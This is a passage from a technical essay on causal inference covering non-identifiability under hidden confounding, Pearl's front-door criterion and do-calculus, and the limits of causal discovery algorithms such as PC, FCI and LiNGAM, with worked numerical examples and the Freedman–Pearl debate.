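### A hidden virus and the same table

Graph A leaves out HPV. Graph C below allows for an unmeasured virus that may affect both the infections and the cancer, and it keeps the arrows from the infections to the cancer.

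```
Graph C: a hidden virus may affect everything

          ┌──→ herpes ─────┐
virus ────┼──→ chlamydia ──┼──→ cancer
          └────────────────┘
```

To prove that an effect is not identifiable, it is enough to produce two models that fit the same graph and the same data but give different effects. For graph C this is easy. Let the virus come in four types, one for each combination of infections in Freedman's table, and let a woman's type settle which infections she has:

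| Virus type | Share of women | Herpes | Chlamydia | Cancer rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | yes | yes | 200 |
| 2 | 25.2% | yes | no | 116 |
| 3 | 4.9% | no | yes | 180 |
| 4 | 64.9% | no | no | 80 |

The shares follow from the 13/43 and from how common chlamydia is: 1 in 6 among women with herpes and 7 in 100 among women without it.

The two models differ only in their equation for cancer. In the *infection model*, a woman's cancer rate depends on her infections, and the virus type affects the rate only by determining which infections she has. In the *virus model*, the rate depends only on the virus type. Both models reproduce Freedman's table because each combination of infections occurs with only one virus type.

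Suppose an intervention keeps every woman free of chlamydia. In the infection model, the rate for type 1 falls from 200 to 116 and the rate for type 3 from 180 to 80, so the overall rate is 91. If every woman had chlamydia, it would be 186. In the virus model, the overall rate is 100 either way. The effect of chlamydia is 95 in the infection model and 0 in the virus model, so graph C does not identify it.

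It is implausible that a virus determines a woman's other infections in this way, but the proof requires only that the graph permit both models. Graph C does, because it does not limit the strength of the effects its arrows represent. A biologist who knew that the virus had only a weak influence on chlamydia could exclude the virus model, but she would be using knowledge that the graph does not contain.

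A proof of non-identifiability shows that the graph and the observed distribution together do not determine the effect, however large the sample or good the statistical method. It does not show that the effect is zero, or that all the values consistent with the graph and the distribution are equally likely. Other data or further assumptions may still determine the effect.

The same construction works for any finite table. A hidden variable with one value for each cell can produce every association in the table without any variable in the table affecting the outcome. Freedman made this point with one of Pearl's diagrams, in which two variables seem to cause a third until someone measures the hidden causes of all three. He added that no statistical analysis of the three variables could show which explanation was right.

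### The front door

A hidden common cause does not always prevent identification. Pearl's example is an old hypothesis about smoking, that some people carry a gene which makes them crave nicotine and also gives them lung cancer. Nobody has measured the gene, but suppose that researchers can measure the tar in people's lungs:

```
   ┌──────── genotype (hidden) ────────┐
   ↓                                   ↓
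smoking ──→ tar in the lungs ──→ lung cancer
```

The back-door criterion is no help here, because blocking the path through the genotype would require measuring it. The derivation instead finds the effect of smoking on tar and the effect of tar on cancer, and then combines them. Some invented figures make it easier to follow. Let half the population smoke, and let the rest be as follows:

| | Have tar | Cancer, with tar | Cancer, without tar | Cancer, overall |
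|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 80% | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| Non-smokers | 10% | 12% | 2% | 3% |

The only back-door path from smoking (x) to tar (z) is smoking ← genotype → cancer ← tar, and the collider at cancer blocks it. P(z | do(x)) therefore equals P(z | x), with no adjustment needed. If everyone smoked, 80% of people would have tar in their lungs, compared with 10% if nobody smoked.

**From tar to cancer.** Here there is an open back-door path, tar ← smoking ← genotype → cancer, but smoking lies on it and researchers can record who smokes. Adjusting for smoking gives

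P(y | do(z)) = Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) · P(x′)

where y is cancer and x′ runs over people's actual smoking habits. With tar in everyone's lungs, the cancer rate would be the average of 20% and 12%, which is 16%. With no tar it would be the average of 10% and 2%, which is 6%.

**From smoking to cancer.** Smoking affects cancer only by way of tar, so its effect is the effect of the tar it produces:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) · Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) · P(x′)

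If everyone smoked, the cancer rate would be 0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 6% = 14%. If nobody did, it would be 0.1 × 16% + 0.9 × 6% = 7%. Neither calculation uses the genotype, which is hidden. Smoking accounts for the difference of 7 percentage points between these rates, and the genotype accounts for the other 8 of the 15 points that separate smokers from non-smokers in the table.

Pearl's front-door criterion states the conditions for this formula in general:

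1. The mediator (here tar) lies on every causal route from treatment to outcome.
2. No back-door path from treatment to mediator is open.
3. The treatment blocks every back-door path from mediator to outcome.

In the discussion printed with Pearl's paper, the statisticians David Cox and Nanny Wermuth thought that situations where one could assume this with any confidence were "likely to be exceptional". Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin objected to the tar example. Smokers may be more likely to breathe polluted city air or to spend time with other smokers, and either would put tar in their lungs that did not come from their own cigarettes. Pearl's text had mentioned only the assumption that smoking acts entirely through tar.

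Pearl apologised for the terse summary but replied that all the assumptions are visible in the graph. A common cause of smoking and tar would appear as an additional link, and anyone can see that the graph has no such link. He was right that the graph shows this assumption, but the assumption may still be false, because smokers may breathe dirtier air than other people.

Paul Rosenbaum offered a trial of the cholesterol drug clofibrate as a counterexample to Pearl's theorem. Among patients assigned to the drug, 15% of those who took it reliably died within five years, compared with 25% of those who did not. Rosenbaum drew the chain assignment → amount taken → survival and argued that Pearl's theorem would then imply that clofibrate prolongs life. But in the placebo group the figures were 15% and 28%, so taking pills reliably was associated with survival even when the pills contained no drug.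 Total mortality in the two groups was similar. Pearl answered that the diagram was wrong because it left out whatever influences both pill-taking and survival. The example therefore doesn't refute the theorem, but it shows that applying a valid formula to a plausible but incorrect graph can lead researchers to conclude that an ineffective drug saves lives.

The conditions are easier to defend when the investigator knows what else determines the mediator. Suppose doctors choose between two blood-pressure drugs partly on unrecorded impressions of the patient, and pharmacies substitute one drug for the other when stocks run out. The prescription is the treatment and the drug dispensed is the mediator. A prescription probably affects blood pressure only through the drug the patient gets, and shortages may be unrelated to patients' health. But the third condition fails if pharmacies in poor districts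 run short of one drug more often and their customers are sicker.

### The do-calculus

The back-door and front-door criteria cover only some graphs. Pearl's do-calculus is a set of three rules for rewriting any expression that contains "do", with the aim of reaching one that does not:

1. *Drop an observation:* P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)
2. *Exchange an action for an observation:* P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w)
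3. *Drop an action:* P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)

Each rule applies only if Y and Z are d-separated, given X and W, in a copy of the graph with certain arrows erased. All three rules require erasing the arrows into X, because an intervention overrides the usual causes of X. The second also requires erasing the arrows out of Z, so that only back-door paths from Z remain. The third also requires erasing the arrows into Z, except those into any variable in Z that affects W.

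The last step of the tar derivation uses two of these rules. By ordinary probability, P(y | do(x)) is the sum over z of P(y | do(x), z) · P(z | do(x)). The second rule changes P(y | do(x), z) into P(y | do(x), do(z)), because setting smoking blocks every back-door path from tar to cancer. The third rule then removes do(x), because smoking affects cancer only through tar, which is already set. This leaves P(y | do(z)), which the derivation had already found.

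Pearl compares the calculus to symbolic integration, where it is easy to check an answer but hard to know which trick to try next. In 1995 he did not know whether the three rules were enough to derive a formula for every identifiable effect. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2012), first presented in 2006, proved that they are.

Another 2006 paper, *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012), by Ilya Shpitser and Pearl, describes an algorithm for the search. It returns either a formula or a "hedge", a pattern of hidden common causes around the treatment which shows that no formula exists. The simplest hedge consists of a treatment, its outcome and a hidden cause of both.

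Because the algorithm is complete, it fails only when two models like the infection model and the virus model exist. No other method could then identify the effect from the same graph and data, so the analyst must add assumptions or collect other data.

The 2006 paper also gave a rule for recognising identifiable effects, which required that neither the effect nor any effect of a subset of the treatments on a subset of the outcomes have a hedge. Shpitser (2023), in *When does the ID algorithm fail?*, showed that this rule is wrong, because the effect of setting two treatments together can be identifiable even when the effect of setting one of them alone is not. The error does not affect the algorithm, which is correct. Shpitser credits the statistician Ema Perković with bringing a counterexample to his attention.

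Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, gave the first formal definition of completeness. They confirmed that the do-calculus is complete when the data are the full joint distribution of the observed variables, but found that it is not complete when the investigator has only pieces of that distribution. Their counterexample has this graph:

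W ← X ← hidden cause → Z → T

Suppose that three separate surveys record X with Z, X with T, and Z with W, and that an investigator wants to know how W and T are related. In the simplest version, the correlation between W and T is the correlation of X with T times that of Z with W, divided by that of X with Z. If X and Z are uncorrelated, this formula gives zero divided by zero, although the correct answer is zero. The three surveys determine the answer in every case, but no single formula that the do-calculus can produce covers every case. A failed derivation therefore does not prove that an effect cannot be identified from a combination of surveys.

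An effect that cannot be identified from a graph, even with the full distribution, may still be identifiable under further assumptions, because a graph does not specify the shape of the equations. Suppose a lottery offers a treatment to half of a group of patients, but not everyone follows the lottery's decision. Whatever makes people accept treatment may also affect their recovery, so the effect of treatment is not identifiable from the graph, although the data put bounds on it. But if the offer raises the share treated by 50 percentage points and the share who recover by 10, and the treatment helps everyone equally, its effect must be 10/0.5 = 20 percentage points. This result depends on the assumption of equal benefit, which needs its own evidence.

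The other option is to measure something new. *What Should We Measure Next?* (Väänänen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that takes a graph with an unidentifiable effect and finds every place where measuring one more mediator, or the common causes behind one hidden link, would make the effect identifiable. When a treatment and an outcome have a hidden common cause, measuring that cause identifies the effect through the back-door formula, and measuring the mediators instead identifies it through the front-door formula. Sometimes no single addition is enough, for example when the treatment affects the outcome by two routes and shares a separate hidden cause with the first variable on each route.

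The method could point an investigator to a virus she had not thought of testing for. But it assumes that the new variable shares no hidden causes with the others and that it captures all of the mechanism or confounding it replaces. A formula obtained this way depends on new missing arrows, which also need support.

In *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, Yang and Bareinboim quote the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's motto, "no causes in, no causes out", and describe the general trade-off. Models that encode stronger constraints can answer more questions, but their assumptions are harder to test and sometimes impossible to refute.

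### How doubt reaches the conclusion

Freedman made the same point about statistics in general: "Formal statistical inference is, by its nature, conditional." A researcher tests a hypothesis H while assuming that others, called maintained hypotheses, are true. If the maintained hypotheses remain in doubt, so does the conclusion about H.

His example was one of the first regression studies in social science, in which the statistician Udny Yule asked in 1899 whether giving poor people support outside the poorhouse increased the number of paupers. For London districts in the 1870s, Yule's equation implied that raising the ratio of outside to inside support by 1% would raise the number of paupers by about 0.75%, other things being equal. For the 1880s the figure was 0.32%. To read either number as an effect, one has to assume that support causes poverty and not the reverse, although a district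 with too many paupers for its poorhouse might have had to support them outside. One also has to assume that the equation omits nothing important, but Yule had tried to include economic conditions and given up. A footnote in his paper withdrew the causal reading: "Strictly, for 'due to' read 'associated with.'"

Freedman credited Pearl with stating sharply the assumptions that would justify causal inference from observational data, but thought it a considerable overstatement to say that Pearl had also provided ways to validate them. In his paper, Pearl concedes this as a basic limitation, since observational studies usually cannot test the assumptions in the graph.

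In his reply Pearl argued that science would stall if every study had to retest all its assumptions. An early study without random assignment had suggested that vitamin C prolongs the lives of cancer patients, and a randomised trial then found no benefit. He wrote that later researchers should be able to build that result into their graphs by leaving out the arrow from vitamin C to survival. This is a sensible division of labour, provided that they note the trial's margin of error next to the graph.

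The figure of 95 extra cases per 100,000 shows how doubts add up. It depends on at least five premises:

- Chlamydia and cancer have no common cause except those that act through herpes.
- Chlamydia does not make women more likely to catch herpes.
- An intervention on chlamydia would leave the equation for cancer unchanged.
- One woman's infection does not alter another woman's risk of cancer. Wang and colleagues note that assumptions of this kind often fail for infectious diseases.
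- The records of infections and cancers are correct.

Suppose each of the five premises is 90% likely to be true. If they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 0.5, if no two premises are ever false together, to 0.9, if they are always all true or all false.

A conclusion can be true even if an argument for it has a false premise, so its probability can be higher than the 0.59 probability that all the premises are true. If q is the probability that the conclusion is true when at least one premise is false, the conclusion's total probability is 0.59 + 0.41q. For the claim that chlamydia causes almost exactly 95 extra cases, q is close to zero, because a calculation from a false premise would give the right number only by luck. For the claim that chlamydia causes at least some cases, q is higher. If it were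 one half, the probability of that claim would be about 0.8.

But q depends on how the premises are likely to fail. An epidemiologist who suspects that an unmeasured virus explains the whole association would set q low for both claims, and she would also give the first premise a probability well below 90%.

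## Whether data alone can single out the true graph

The figure of 95 extra cancers depends on an assumed graph. Since about 1990, researchers have written programs that take in a table of data and return one or more graphs, hoping to make that assumption unnecessary. They call this causal discovery. Some of the graphs are correct, but every program relies on causal assumptions that the table does not contain.

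### A rival graph for any data

Igor Mandel, a reader of Pearl's blog, imagined a researcher who wants to know which ingredients give food its calories. She measures carbohydrates, water and fibre, but has never heard of fat or protein. Water and fibre are correlated with calories, so a regression gives them nonzero coefficients, which seem to confirm that water contains calories. Mandel asked whether any method could show her from the data that she was wrong.

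Pearl (2018), in *Can DAGs Do the Un-doable?*, replied that no method could do so without further assumptions. When Mandel hesitated, Pearl supplied a proof. Suppose a criterion uses only the joint distribution of X and Y, and for some distribution it indicates that X causes Y. Pearl builds a rival model in which the arrow runs from Y to X. He adds hidden variables and joins every pair of variables with an arrow, which makes the graph *complete*. A complete graph implies no independences, so with suitable parameters it can fit any joint distribution, including the original one. The criterion must then give the same answer for the rival model, where that answer is wrong. To avoid this mistake, a criterion must use information from outside the distribution.

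Building a rival is easy even without hidden variables. Freedman gives an example with three variables whose correlations are 0.46 for X and Y, 0.50 for X and Z, and 0.42 for Y and Z. An analyst can put the variables in any order, regress each on the earlier ones, and draw the coefficients as arrows:

| Order | Arrows and coefficients |
|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | X → Y 0.46; X → Z 0.39; Y → Z 0.24 |
| Z, Y, X | Z → Y 0.42; Z → X 0.37; Y → X 0.30 |

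Both graphs reproduce all three correlations. Ten variables can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, and each order gives a complete graph that fits the correlations perfectly.

Pearl summed up his proof with Cartwright's motto, "no causes in, no causes out". Freedman had quoted the same words in his 1997 paper as an objection to causal discovery. Pearl takes them as a reason to state causal assumptions openly. He calls an assumption statistical if one can express it in terms of the joint distribution of the observed variables, and causal otherwise. By that test, discovery programs use causal assumptions, though Pearl calls some of them mild.

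Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved a more general result, the causal hierarchy theorem. It distinguishes questions about what one would observe, what would happen under an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case had things been different. For almost every structural model, another model implies the same answers to all observational questions but a different answer to at least one question about interventions. Likewise, the answers to all questions about interventions almost never settle every question about what would have happened had things been different.

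"Almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, just as a dart thrown at random has zero probability of landing exactly on a given line. The theorem assumes that only the distribution is known. It leaves at least one effect undetermined, though not necessarily all, and it does not rule out computing an effect from data together with an assumed graph.

### Chains, forks and colliders

Complete graphs fit everything because they forbid nothing. A graph with missing arrows implies independences, and if those independences appear in the data, they can narrow the choice. With three variables in a row there are four possibilities:

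| Graph | X and Z | X and Z, holding Y fixed |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | associated | independent |
| X ← Y ← Z | associated | independent |
| X ← Y → Z | associated | independent |
| X → Y ← Z | independent | associated |

The two chains (X → Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z) and the fork (X ← Y → Z) imply the same pattern of independence, so no test of independence can tell them apart. Researchers call such graphs Markov equivalent. Yet changing X would change Z only in the first chain. The collider (X → Y ← Z) implies a different pattern, so independence tests can distinguish it from the other three.

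Two causal graphs are Markov equivalent if they have the same adjacencies and the same unshielded colliders. Two variables are adjacent if an arrow joins them in either direction. A collider is unshielded if the two causes that point into it are not adjacent. When they are adjacent, the collider does not show up in the data, because its two causes are associated anyway.

The 25 directed acyclic graphs on three variables fall into 11 equivalence classes, and the 543 on four variables fall into 185. The six complete graphs on three variables form a single class. Freedman's cancer table fits all six, because herpes, chlamydia and cancer are all associated with one another, and holding any one of them fixed does not make the other two independent. In two of the six graphs, cancer causes both infections. Graph B is not among the six because it includes a fourth variable, HPV.

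### How the PC algorithm draws arrows

The best-known discovery program, the PC algorithm, uses independence tests to find the equivalence class of the true graph. It is named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, who presented it with Richard Scheines in their 1993 book *Causation, Prediction, and Search*.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, used weight, exercise and internet use in 2012 to explain how data can orient arrows. The figures below are invented. Suppose a survey covers 1,000 people in each of four groups and finds that these shares of them exercise:

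| | Light internet use | Heavy internet use |
|---|---|---|
| Not overweight | 60% | 40% |
| Overweight | 30% | 10% |

The survey also asks about sore muscles. Half of those who exercise have them and a tenth of the others do, whatever their weight or internet use. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. **Join every pair.** Four variables give six lines, so far without arrowheads.
2. **Remove lines between independent variables.** Half of heavy internet users are overweight, and so are half of light users, so the line between weight and internet use goes. Weight and soreness are associated, since 30% of people of normal weight are sore and only 18% of overweight people. But among people who exercise the association vanishes, as it does among those who do not, so this line goes too. The line between internet use and soreness goes for the same reason. Three lines remain, all of them ending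 at exercise.
3. **Find the unshielded colliders.** Weight and internet use are independent without holding exercise fixed. If exercise were the middle of a chain or fork between them, they would be associated. Exercise must therefore be a collider, with arrows from both weight and internet use.
4. **Orient what is left.** An arrow from soreness to exercise would make exercise a collider between weight and soreness as well. Those two would then be independent without holding exercise fixed, and they are not. The arrow must run from exercise to soreness.

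```
overweight ────┐
               ├──→ exercise ──→ sore muscles
internet use ──┘
```

The result is striking. From a single survey, with no information about what happened first, the algorithm has found that excess weight discourages exercise and not that exercise reduces weight. It needs several assumptions to get there:

- The causal Markov condition holds.
- The distribution is faithful, so every independence comes from the structure of the graph.
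- No two of the variables have a hidden common cause. Researchers call this causal sufficiency.
- Causes do not run in a circle, as they would if weight affected exercise and exercise then affected weight.
- The way people entered the survey did not itself create or hide associations.
- The tests of independence give the right answers.

Suppose a chronic illness that the survey does not record makes some people gain weight and stops them exercising. The illness could produce the same independences even if weight had no effect on exercise. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) describes causal sufficiency, the assumption that every common cause is measured, as "inevitably violated", because nobody can observe every variable.

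A related algorithm, FCI, does not need this assumption, as Spirtes and Zhang (2014) note in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects*. On the same data, it would leave open whether weight affects exercise but keep the arrow from exercise to soreness. If exercise and soreness had a hidden common cause, exercise would be a collider between weight and that cause, so weight and soreness would be associated among people who exercise, but in the data they are not. This conclusion still requires faithfulness, which Zhang and Spirtes, in *The three faces of faithfulness*, call the most controversial assumption of the approach.

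### Effects that cancel

Suppose that exercise helps people lose weight directly, with a coefficient of 0.3, but also increases their appetite, with a coefficient of 0.6. Appetite in turn affects weight loss with a coefficient of −0.5. If each variable has a variance of 1, the correlation between exercise and weight loss is

0.3 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0

The two effects cancel, so exercise and weight loss are independent although one causes the other. The PC algorithm removes the line between them. It then finds that they become associated when it holds appetite fixed, and returns exercise → appetite ← weight loss. According to this graph, exercise has no effect on weight, and weight loss changes appetite. Both conclusions are false, and a larger sample would not correct them, because the false graph can produce exactly the same correlations without any cancellation.

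Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines defended faithfulness as the assumption that independences do not come from "accidents of parameter values". If someone draws the three coefficients at random from a smooth distribution, the probability that they cancel exactly is zero.

One problem with this defence is that it assumes a particular process generates the coefficients. Wang and colleagues point out in *Causal Inference* that "sample uniformly" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a parameterisation of the distributions. Their example is the set of distributions in which a variable A is independent of B and also of D, almost none of which is faithful to any directed acyclic graph.

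A staircase light with a switch at each end is an everyday example. An electrician deliberately wired it so that flipping either switch changes the light. If the upstairs switch is up half the time, whatever the position of the downstairs switch, the light is on half the time for either position of the downstairs switch. The downstairs switch therefore controls the light but is statistically independent of it.

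Another reason for doubt is that directed acyclic graphs can faithfully represent only a small share of the possible patterns of independence. *Uniform consistency in causal inference* (Robins, Scheines and colleagues, 2003) cites a count of 18,300 different sets of independences that can hold among four variables. Directed acyclic graphs on those variables can faithfully represent fewer than 1,000 of them. The paper concentrates on those few because they come with a clear account of how causes could have generated the data. That makes them worth studying, but it is not evidence that they occur more often in nature.

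### The dispute over real samples

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines offered their algorithms as an improvement on the regressions that social scientists used to find causes. Freedman ran their software on their own examples and reported "one small disaster after another". He also wrote a critique with the philosopher Paul Humphreys.

One data set contained the scores of 6,224 people on the Armed Forces Qualification Test and on seven shorter tests, some of which count towards the overall score. Given the information that the overall score causes none of the others, the program correctly identified arithmetical reasoning, numerical operations and word knowledge as components, but an ordinary regression identified the same three. The program also drew a loop from mechanical comprehension through arithmetical reasoning, word knowledge and general science back to mechanical comprehension, although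 its assumptions exclude loops. Without the extra information, the program made the overall score a cause of its own components. For data on the age at which women have their first child, its graph showed race and religion as causes of the region where a woman grew up.

These failures belong to one early program, but Freedman's other objection applies to any method that infers causes from independences, because such a method needs the independence to be exact. A study of 72 countries had concluded that foreign investment leads governments to exclude their citizens from politics. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines suggested that the study had confused cause and effect, since investment and exclusion were uncorrelated. But the sample correlation was −0.175, with a standard error of about 0.12, so the true correlation could be −0.175, zero or 0.00001. Freedman pointed out that the criticism holds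 only if the true correlation is exactly zero, which no sample can show.

The table below uses the weight-loss example to show how serious the problem is. The direct effect of exercise stays at 0.3, and only the strength of appetite changes. The last column gives the number of people needed for a 50% chance of detecting the correlation between exercise and weight loss at the usual 5% significance level.

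| Effect of appetite on weight loss | Correlation of exercise and weight loss | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.06 | 1,100 |
| −0.49 | 0.006 | 107,000 |
| −0.499 | 0.0006 | 10.7 million |

All three rows satisfy faithfulness, because the correlation is never exactly zero. For each row, a large enough sample will prevent the mistake, which statisticians call pointwise consistency. But no single sample size is large enough for every row one could add, as uniform consistency would require. An analyst who knew that exercise comes before appetite, and appetite before weight loss, could avoid the difficulty by regressing weight loss on the other two, which would reveal the 0.3.

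If there may be hidden variables, even knowing the order in time is not enough. In an example by Robins and colleagues, smoking affects a disease with a coefficient of 0.72, but an unmeasured common cause contributes 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.72, so the two cancel and smoking and the disease are uncorrelated. They proved that when the common cause is unmeasured, no uniformly consistent test can decide whether smoking affects the disease, even assuming faithfulness. Nor does any valid confidence interval narrow in on the effect as the sample grows. For linear models with normally distributed variables, they also showed that measuring more variables does not help if there may still be hidden ones. A randomised experiment does allow uniformly consistent tests. Scheines and Spirtes, two of the method's inventors, co-wrote the paper, which was published in 2003.

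Pointwise consistency is also a weak guarantee because any program can be made to meet it, as Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) show in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*. One only has to run the program alongside an algorithm that is already consistent, score both graphs on how well they fit the data, and return the one that scores better.

Whether the limit matters in practice depends partly on how likely hidden common causes are. Robins and Wasserman, in *The Impossibility of Inferring Causation from Association without Background Knowledge*, argue that the favourable theorems implicitly assume a substantial probability that there are none. If that probability is small relative to the sample size, the data never settle the question, even under faithfulness. They think this is the case in epidemiology, economics and the social sciences, where there are so many possible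 common causes that it would be surprising if none were real.

In his lecture notes *Causal Inference*, Larry Wasserman describes a case in which three variables follow one another in time and the first is independent of the third once the second is held fixed. A discovery algorithm infers from this that nothing in "the Universe" confounds the second and the third. Wasserman finds this inference astounding and titles the section "Causal Discovery Is Impossible". The theorems show that no method can guarantee a low error rate across all faithful models, which is a weaker claim than the title makes. An investigator with good reasons to rule out hidden causes and near-cancellations can still learn something from the data.

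Defenders of the method have tried to state what such an investigator would have to assume. Zhang and Spirtes (2012), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, first presented in 2003, considered two stronger versions of faithfulness:

- Under λ-strong faithfulness, whenever the graph leaves a path open between two variables, their correlation is larger than some fixed number λ, ignoring its sign. If no hidden common causes exist, algorithms like PC are then uniformly consistent, however small λ is.
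- Under the k-constraint, weak arrows may exist, but a small correlation must mean a small direct effect. With k = 0.05, a direct effect of 0.3 has to leave a correlation of at least 0.015, which excludes the last two rows of the table. The algorithm must answer "no conclusion" more often.

Zhang and Spirtes add that social scientists who drop variables with insignificant coefficients already assume something like the k-constraint. They are probably right about the practice, but the assumption could be false even if many researchers make it.

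Near-cancellation is also much more common than exact cancellation. If each of the three coefficients in the exercise example is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the direct and indirect effects add up to less than 0.1 in absolute value about 10% of the time. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, calculated lower bounds on how much of the space of linear models violates strong faithfulness. In their simulations, the share rose significantly as they added cycles to the graph's skeleton, which is the graph without its arrowheads. So the probability-zero argument for faithfulness does not support the stronger assumption that finite samples require.

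Pearl defended the search for causes differently, in a comment that Freedman printed. He argued that an investigator who knows a hidden equation ties the parameters together is wasting time and public money, because a model whose parameters cannot change separately is useless for predicting interventions. For accidental cancellation, he suggested repeating the study under slightly different conditions. If appetite's effect moved from −0.5 to −0.4 in a second town, the correlation would rise from zero to 0.06, and a survey of a few thousand people would probably detect it. This is a good suggestion, but it assumes that both towns have the same arrows and that only their strengths differ.

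### Using the shape of the noise

Some newer methods can choose between X → Y and Y → X, which PC cannot do with only two variables. They assume that each effect is a function of its causes plus independent noise. LiNGAM, the best known of them, also assumes that the function is linear and that the noise does not follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve).

A small example shows why this helps. Let X be 1 or −1 with equal probability, let the noise e also be 1 or −1, independently of X, and let Y = X + e. There are four equally likely cases. A regression of Y on X has a slope of 1, and a regression of X on Y has a slope of ½. The last two columns show what each regression leaves unexplained:

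| X | e | Y | Y − X | X − Y/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

In the true direction, the remainder Y − X is 1 or −1 equally often for either value of X, so it is independent of X. In the false direction, the remainder is always 0 when Y is 2 or −2, and never 0 when Y is 0. Because this remainder depends on Y, Y → X cannot be a linear model with independent noise. If X and e followed bell curves, the remainder would be independent in both directions, and the method could not identify the true one.

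Pearl's proof still holds here, because a model with the arrow reversed also reproduces the table exactly. In that model, Y comes first and is 0 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time and −2 a quarter of the time. X is then 1 when Y is 2 and −1 when Y is −2, and a coin flip decides between 1 and −1 when Y is 0. LiNGAM excludes this model only because a coin flip that affects X only when Y is 0 is not additive noise. As Pearl told Mandel, assumptions about noise restrict the process that generates the data, so they are causal assumptions.

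Whether these assumptions are plausible depends on the subject. A biologist may have reason to think that measurement errors and small disturbances add up, but the sum of many small disturbances tends towards a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), and the method fails when the noise is Gaussian. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) warns that as noise approaches the Gaussian, or a curved relation approaches a straight line, the available sample may contain too little information to find the graph, even though in theory the data determine it.

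### Tests where the true graph is known

Freedman conceded that the algorithms of the 1990s did very well on simulated data. Most evaluations still use simulations, because the true graph is seldom known for real data. A researcher draws a random graph, gives its arrows random strengths, generates data from it and checks how much of the graph an algorithm recovers. A common score is the structural Hamming distance, the number of arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to get the true graph.

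Kugler and colleagues used simulations to show how much the simulation design affects which algorithm performs better. They compared two modern algorithms, FLOP and DirectLiNGAM, on linear models with 50 variables and 1,000 observations, generating 50 graphs for each setting. FLOP uses only correlations, so it can find an equivalence class but not a single graph, and the researchers picked one graph from the class at random. DirectLiNGAM, a version of LiNGAM, requires non-Gaussian noise, which the main comparison used.

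On random graphs in which each variable had four direct causes on average, FLOP still came closer to the true graph than DirectLiNGAM, which should have had the advantage. These graphs contain so many unshielded colliders that their equivalence classes are small, so choosing at random among the few similar graphs in a class adds few errors. Kugler and colleagues then replaced the random graphs with chains that have no colliders. A chain of 50 variables is equivalent to 49 other graphs. FLOP still found the links, but choosing their directions at random could reverse any number of the 49 arrows, and DirectLiNGAM did better.

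Other changes hurt mainly one method. As the researchers added arrows to the random graphs, FLOP rapidly got worse while DirectLiNGAM held up fairly well. They suspect that near-cancellation explains this, since correlations tend to shrink when each variable has many causes. When they made the noise closer to Gaussian, DirectLiNGAM failed and FLOP was unaffected.

Simulated data can also reveal the causal order through the variables' variances. Suppose X has a variance of 1, Y is X plus noise with a variance of 1, and Z is Y plus more noise of the same kind. Their variances are 1, 2 and 3, so sorting the variables by variance puts them in causal order. Alexander Reisach and colleagues showed in 2021 that common benchmarks have this property to a high degree, and that a well-known algorithm called NOTEARS implicitly relied on it. In real data, a variable's variance depends on its units. A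 height in millimetres has a million times the variance of the same height in metres, but changing the units doesn't change its causes or effects.

Researchers have tried to repair the benchmarks by rescaling the variables. Kugler and colleagues found that one such repair restricts the strengths of the arrows to a range where near-cancellations are more likely, which puts other algorithms at a disadvantage. They conjecture that no benchmark is neutral. They also defend some of the supposed flaws, citing evidence that variance follows causal order in some real data. And they think it is contrived to make algorithms guess the order of events in studies where investigators know when they took each measurement.

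Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control*, designed an algorithm to make fewer false claims. When different tests of independence disagree about whether a variable is a collider, PC draws arrows according to the independence it happened to find first. The new algorithm marks the directions as ambiguous. For linear Gaussian models without hidden common causes, and under a much weaker version of faithfulness, Jahn and colleagues proved a limit on false discoveries. The output represents a set of graphs, and in the best of them the expected share of false links is at most

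(Δ + 1) · α + p

where Δ is the largest number of neighbours any variable has, α is the significance level of the tests, and p is the probability that a preliminary step misses a link. With three neighbours, α = 0.01 and p = 0.01, the limit is 5%.

Among 1,000 randomly generated models with ten variables each, violations of faithfulness were very common at the level that finite samples can detect, although exact violations have probability zero. On three models built to contain cancellations, the new algorithm made almost no false discoveries, while PC and two other established algorithms made errors.

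Jahn and colleagues also ran the algorithms on 10,000 observations of 11 variables from a light tunnel, a laboratory device whose causal graph is known. Their algorithm performed about as well overall as the established ones, but it avoided wrong directions largely by leaving many directions undetermined. They note that intervening on just two of the 11 variables would determine most of these.

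## How data can count against a graph

An investigator who already has a graph needs less from her data than a discovery program, which tries to pick one graph out of many. She can work out what the data should look like if her graph is true, then check whether they do. A mismatch counts against the graph, but a match is harder to interpret because other graphs often predict the same data.

### What a missing arrow predicts

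*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) uses a graph like this one as an illustration:

```
    ┌──→ B ──┐
A ──┤        ├──→ D ──→ E
    └──→ C ──┘
```

Five variables form ten pairs, and arrows join five of them. Each of the other five pairs yields a testable implication, a pattern that the data must show if the graph is true:

- B and C are independent among cases with the same A.
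- A and D are independent among cases with the same B and C.
- E is independent of A, of B and of C among cases with the same D.

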